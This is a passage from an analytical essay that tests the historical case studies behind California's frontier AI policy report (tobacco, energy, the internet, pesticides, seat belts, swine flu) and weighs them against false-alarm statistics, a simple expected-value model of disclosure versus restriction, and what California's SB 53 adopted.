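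| Earlier action was feasible and would have helped | Tobacco: a federal agency had already issued a stronger warning rule when Congress replaced it | Energy: governments had much of the evidence but no cheap substitute for fossil fuels |
| AI shares the relevant features | Internet: nobody can recall released model weights, and a widely used agent protocol began without authentication | Tobacco: death certificates already recorded the harm |

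Every premise has some support, but no case supports all of them well. Tobacco is the best evidence that delay leads to deaths and that a better rule was available, though it is also the case least like the disputed AI risks. The energy case is closer to AI but gives the weakest grounds for thinking earlier assessment would have changed policy.

Each of the three cases, followed from start to finish, supports a sensible policy that is much narrower than "act early". The tobacco case supports a blunt warning on a product known to kill. The energy case supports checking what companies tell the public, and the internet case supports building authentication into a protocol while few people use it. A reader could build a strong argument by combining tobacco's proven harm, Exxon's good climate models and the internet's lock-in, but following each case in full is fairer because no single industry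 had all three.

A state's ability to act effectively also depends on geography. Bommasani and colleagues concede that a government can regulate pesticides, building codes, seat belts and, for the most part, tobacco within its borders, while computing technology crosses them. California can inspect buildings in Fresno, for example, but people there can use a model trained in China over the internet. California still has more influence than most states because many leading developers are based there.

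Governments hear many warnings, and acting on all of them would be expensive. Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would follow only if warnings like those about AI are right often enough, or concern large enough harms, to justify acting on the ones that turn out to be wrong, which none of the three cases can show.

### What cases chosen for their endings can show

John Gerring, a political scientist whom Bommasani and colleagues cite, argued in a 2004 article that studying a few cases closely is better for learning how a cause produces its effect than for measuring how large or common the effect is. The tobacco case is useful for the first purpose because it shows in detail how companies prolonged a dispute, and anyone drafting a disclosure law can use that knowledge.

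Bommasani and colleagues cite Gerring for the more ambitious aim of drawing lessons from one case that apply to a "broader universe of cases". They do not say which cases belong in this universe. If it consists of products whose makers privately had good evidence of serious harm, tobacco is a good example, but nobody yet knows whether frontier AI belongs. If it consists of technologies that experts have warned about, AI certainly belongs, but the three cases are a poor sample because harm followed in all of them.

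Studying only technologies that turned out to be harmful is an example of what researchers call selection on the outcome. Suppose that ten out of a hundred new technologies are seriously harmful and that experts warned early about nine of them. Anyone who studied only the harmful technologies would find that experts had warned about 90% of them, and might conclude that governments should listen. But suppose experts also warned about 45 of the 90 harmless ones. Then only nine of their 54 warnings, or one in six, would have been right. If they had warned about just one harmless technology, nine warnings in ten would have been right. The ten harmful technologies would have the same histories in both cases, so studying them alone can't show how often warnings are right.

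Doll and Hill's hospital study had a comparison group of patients without lung cancer, but the California report's main cases have no such group. A better study would resemble Doll and Hill's later work on doctors, listing the serious warnings that experts published in a year such as 1970 and then counting how many came true. The result would still be only an average, and the warnings about AI might be better or worse founded than most.

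The cases still disprove some general claims, for which one counterexample is enough. They show that a company with evidence of danger will not always publish it, and that a lack of proof does not always mean a product is safe. They also show what can go wrong when a warning is true, but a legislator cannot learn from them how likely this particular warning is to be true.

Bommasani and colleagues report in the final version that some readers of the March draft complained that the cases left out policy failures. These readers presumably meant rules that turned out to be useless or harmful, since the tobacco and energy cases are largely about governments failing to act. The final version contains no such case.

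### Testing the claims about what would have happened

The claim that earlier action would have helped is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one decision had been different. Bommasani and colleagues explain their focus on critical junctures by citing *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a 1996 book edited by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. According to Tetlock and Belkin, a good counterfactual specifies which decision changes and what result follows. It alters as little of real history as possible, and the change must not undo the other conditions the result depends on. It also fits well-established theory and statistics, and ideally implies something else that researchers can check.

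The 1965 cigarette label does fairly well on these tests. The imagined change, in which Congress leaves the Federal Trade Commission's stronger rule alone, is small and definite. Researchers can also check whether stronger warnings reduce smoking, and modern trials suggest that they help a little. The hardest test is whether other conditions would have stayed the same. A Congress willing to leave the rule alone would have been less friendly to tobacco companies and might also have raised cigarette taxes or restricted advertising, which would make it hard to say how much of any fall in smoking was due to the label.

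The energy counterfactual is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues write that third-party assessment "could have empowered policymakers", but name no assessor, date or decision. If, for example, an outside reviewer had published John Laurmann's briefing in March 1980, the leaders of the G7 would still have faced an oil crisis that summer, and they already had access to the Charney report's warning. A different climate policy would have required a different oil price, cheaper alternatives or different leaders.

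"Securing the internet" is also too vague to test, but requiring signed routes in 1989 is a definite proposal, though a technically demanding one.

Bommasani and colleagues usually write that earlier action "could have" helped, which is easy to defend because it claims only that a better outcome was possible. Justifying public spending or restrictions on a product requires the stronger claim that earlier action would probably have led to a better outcome. Of the three cases, only tobacco comes close to supporting that claim.

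### Pesticides, building codes and seat belts

The California report also gives three short examples of regulation that worked. They help correct the impression that governments always act too late, but they are better evidence that industries can prosper under safety rules than that governments can act before harm occurs.

Pesticide regulation comes closest to early action. A manufacturer has to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data before it can sell a new pesticide, so the agency can reject a chemical that has never injured anyone. But this system became strict only after years of harm, when Congress greatly strengthened the pesticide law in 1972. That same year, the EPA banned most uses of DDT, which Americans had used widely for more than 25 years.

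Bommasani and colleagues praise the system's flexibility, including conditional registration, which lets a company sell some products while it completes the remaining studies. They say less about who does the testing. Manufacturers run or pay for most of the studies, and in 1976 federal inspectors found serious problems at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a private company that had tested many pesticides for their makers and had falsified data. The laboratory was separate from the manufacturers but depended on them for business, so its history supports the report's warning about auditors' incentives better than the passage does. The passage also wrongly names California's Department of Toxic Substances Control, which deals mainly with hazardous waste. The Department of Pesticide Regulation decides which pesticides companies may sell in the state.

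Building codes prevent harm in new buildings, but they are usually based on lessons from earlier disasters. An earthquake wrecked many schools around Long Beach in March 1933, and within about a month California passed a law setting stricter standards for school construction. Engineers could write those standards because they had seen which buildings fell down and had a tested theory of why. AI developers have no comparable record of failures or tested theory of why they happen.

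The report's details are again unreliable. The passage is about homes, but its figures for stairs and railings come from workplace safety rules. It suggests that limiting gaps in upper-floor railings to 9 inches keeps toddlers from slipping through. A toddler could easily fit through a 9-inch gap, and California's residential code generally limits gaps to about 4 inches.

Seat belts are a response to observed harm. By 1968, when the federal government began requiring them in new cars, road accidents were killing more than 50,000 Americans a year. Volvo had introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, so this is another case of delay. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a success because belts save many lives without making cars less useful. They add that society "certainly has just a fraction of the time" to settle the rules for AI, but the history of seat belts doesn't support that certainty.

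They also leave out an embarrassing episode in which federal rules led manufacturers to fit most 1974 cars with a device that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Many drivers hated it and some disconnected it, and before the end of 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring it. Seat belts were a proven remedy for a real danger, but the requirement failed because people would not put up with the device.

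The ozone layer would have been a better example of acting before harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chemicals used in spray cans would damage it. The United States banned most uses of the chemicals in spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Cheap substitutes for spray cans made the decision easier. An early warning can also lead to new evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say that the prediction itself motivated people to look for the damage.

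### How often alarms prove false

Critics of early regulation often say that it makes governments regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first volume, published in 2001, had described only real dangers that governments ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

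Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They borrowed a scale from climate science on which high confidence means 67–95%. Studying a risk did not count as acting to reduce it.

Through literature searches and interviews, they collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, most of them from a few books critical of environmental regulation. They then checked each against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Where no recent international review existed, they turned to national agencies, and after that to individual studies. The chapter's list gives these totals:

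| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Real risk of a different kind | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Only 4 of the 88 cases (5%) were false positives by this definition. This is good evidence that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong about their own examples. It does not mean that 95% of warnings are right, because Hansen and Tickner began with alleged false alarms, not a representative set of warnings or regulations. Their sample therefore also depends on how other people judged the outcomes.

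The result also depends on the 32 unresolved cases. If all of them were harmless and the authorities had acted on them, the false positives would rise to 36, or 41%. Among only the cases with a clear verdict of real or false, 4 of 32 were false, or 12.5%. Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

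The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed the classification in 2007, after an earlier version of the study appeared, and some of the classifications look doubtful. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers it generally safe. They list genetically modified organisms as unresolved, but in 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe to eat than other foods. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

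Their definition also leaves out two kinds of harmful mistake. A government can respond to a real hazard with a rule that costs far more than it saves, and the case would still count as a real risk. An alarm can also do harm even if no regulation follows. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, British parents became less willing to vaccinate their children. Larger studies did not find the link.

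Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. They did not count the false negatives, so the comparison is an impression. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that critics have documented fewer clear cases of needless regulation than the critics claim.

### What the false alarms cost

Two of the four false positives involved rules like those a government might impose on AI. In 1977 the United States required a warning on products containing saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism probably did not apply to people. The warning was fairly cheap and shoppers could ignore it, but Congress did not remove it until 2000, years after the case for it had weakened.

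The other is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. After studies suggested harm in animals, the FDA approved no new uses from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. The Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation were 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and that treating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year. But many shoppers did not want irradiated food, and better hygiene could provide some of the same protection, so the delay cost less than these estimates suggest.

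The best-documented mistake is the American swine flu programme of 1976, a vaccination campaign rather than a restriction on a product. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. He said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution".

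The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because it appeared to be linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By the middle of that month, officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner estimate that one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed the syndrome, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Their estimate implies roughly 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated. Federal, state and local governments spent about $124 million on the programme, and the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost the federal government about $100 million more.

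The decision was still easier to defend in March than it looked in December. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented an equal loss, a $135 million programme would have paid for itself if the chance of a pandemic was about 3.5%. At the eventual cost of roughly $224 million, and with a vaccine that prevented only half the loss, the chance would have had to be about 11%. Either probability was plausible given what scientists believed about flu at the time.

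The process was harder to defend. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because they feared that distribution would take too long, but the advisory committee apparently never debated the idea openly. Before the programme ended, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Officials could have decided to make the vaccine first and then looked at new evidence before deciding whether to inject it.

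### When disclosure is enough

The more burdensome an action is, the stronger the warning a government needs before taking it. This is why the difference between evidence-generating policy and restrictive policy matters so much to the California report.

Suppose that a true warning means a loss of 200 units. A disclosure law costs 1 unit and, if the warning is true, averts 100 units of the loss. A restriction costs 20 units and averts 160. If the warning is false, neither law averts anything, but society still pays for it. With *p* as the probability that the warning is true, the expected net benefits are:

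- Disclosure: 100*p* − 1
- Restriction: 160*p* − 20

Disclosure is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 1%, as is restriction if *p* is above 12.5%. Restriction is better than disclosure only if 160*p* − 20 is greater than 100*p* − 1, which requires *p* to be above about 32%.

| Probability that the warning is true | Disclosure | Restriction | Disclosure that averts only 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
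| 0.5% | −0.5 | −19.2 | −0.99 |
| 5% | 4 | −12 | −0.9 |
| 20% | 19 | 12 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 49 | 60 | 0 |

With these numbers, a legislator who puts the probability at 2% and another who puts it at 30% should both vote for disclosure. This is probably the best reply to the objection about case selection. The three histories cannot show how often warnings are right, but legislators don't need an accurate estimate of that to justify a cheap enough policy.

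The result then depends on whether disclosure works. A disclosure law averts harm only if the developer's tests detect the danger, somebody acts on the results, and they act in time. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, all three succeed about 51% of the time, and the law averts about 102 of the 200 units on average, close to the 100 in the example. If the chance that somebody acts falls to about 1.6% and the other two stay at 80%, the law averts only about 2 units on average.

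The net benefit of disclosure is then 2*p* − 1, so the law breaks even only when the probability reaches 50%, and by that point restriction is already far better. Disclosure is now never the best choice. The legislator should do nothing if the probability is below 12.5% and restrict if it is above. The history of tobacco is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the main findings about lung cancer were public for years before the government acted on them.

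The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If each policy averted ten times as much loss at the same cost, disclosure would be worthwhile at probabilities above 0.1%, and restriction would be better than disclosure above about 3%. People who fear an extreme catastrophe can therefore favour restriction even if they think it unlikely. The three cases do not settle whether they are right, because none is evidence of how large a loss from AI would be.

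The choice in the example is also final, whereas a state can start with disclosure and add restrictions if the results are alarming. Some companies object to disclosure because it could lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that legislators would pass any such restrictions because the information persuaded them. This answer is convincing if the danger grows slowly, but less so if a single event does most of the damage or the developer has already released the weights, because a restriction may then come too late.

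### What SB 53 took from the cases

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, consists almost entirely of evidence-generating policy and adopts much of what Bommasani and colleagues drew from the tobacco case. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law also goes beyond transparency by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the kind of conduct described in the tobacco and energy cases. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, a small sum for a company with annual revenue above $500 million.

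The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who came across a worrying test result might not qualify. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Bommasani and colleagues added this concern to their historical section after the March draft.

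SB 53's incident reporting system closely follows the advice in California's report. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended combining compulsory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by users, and starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that trivial reports would not bury important ones. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents and members of the public may do so. A drawback of the narrow definition is that it probably excludes the Medicare breach.

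SB 53 does much less to apply the lesson from energy, which was to verify what companies claim. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The law also does not give outside researchers the safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

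SB 53 largely omits the lesson from the internet. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to build safety into early designs, but the law sets no minimum standard for a model or an agent protocol. A developer has to follow its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic therefore did not necessarily break the law when it dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026.

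Casper and colleagues list 15 evidence-seeking measures against which the law can also be judged. On a generous reading, SB 53 adopts six: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It partly adopts two more, outside assessment and access to documents. It does not require developers to register their models, report their computing power or document how they would shut a model down.

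Casper and colleagues argue that such rules are a light burden because the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. This makes the low cost in the example realistic, but it also reduces the benefit. If a company would have published its framework anyway, the law's only effect is to require the company to keep publishing it and tell the truth in it. The law should make more difference to a developer that would otherwise have published little.

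The law took effect in January 2026, and there is still little public evidence of how it works. Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised summaries each year, with the first due in January 2027. These may show how many incidents developers report, but not which companies had them.

An early dispute shows how the published frameworks can be used. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

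Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had little to compare the release with. But OpenAI wrote both the promise and the ambiguous wording, and SB 53 does not require a state agency to approve a framework before a developer relies on it.
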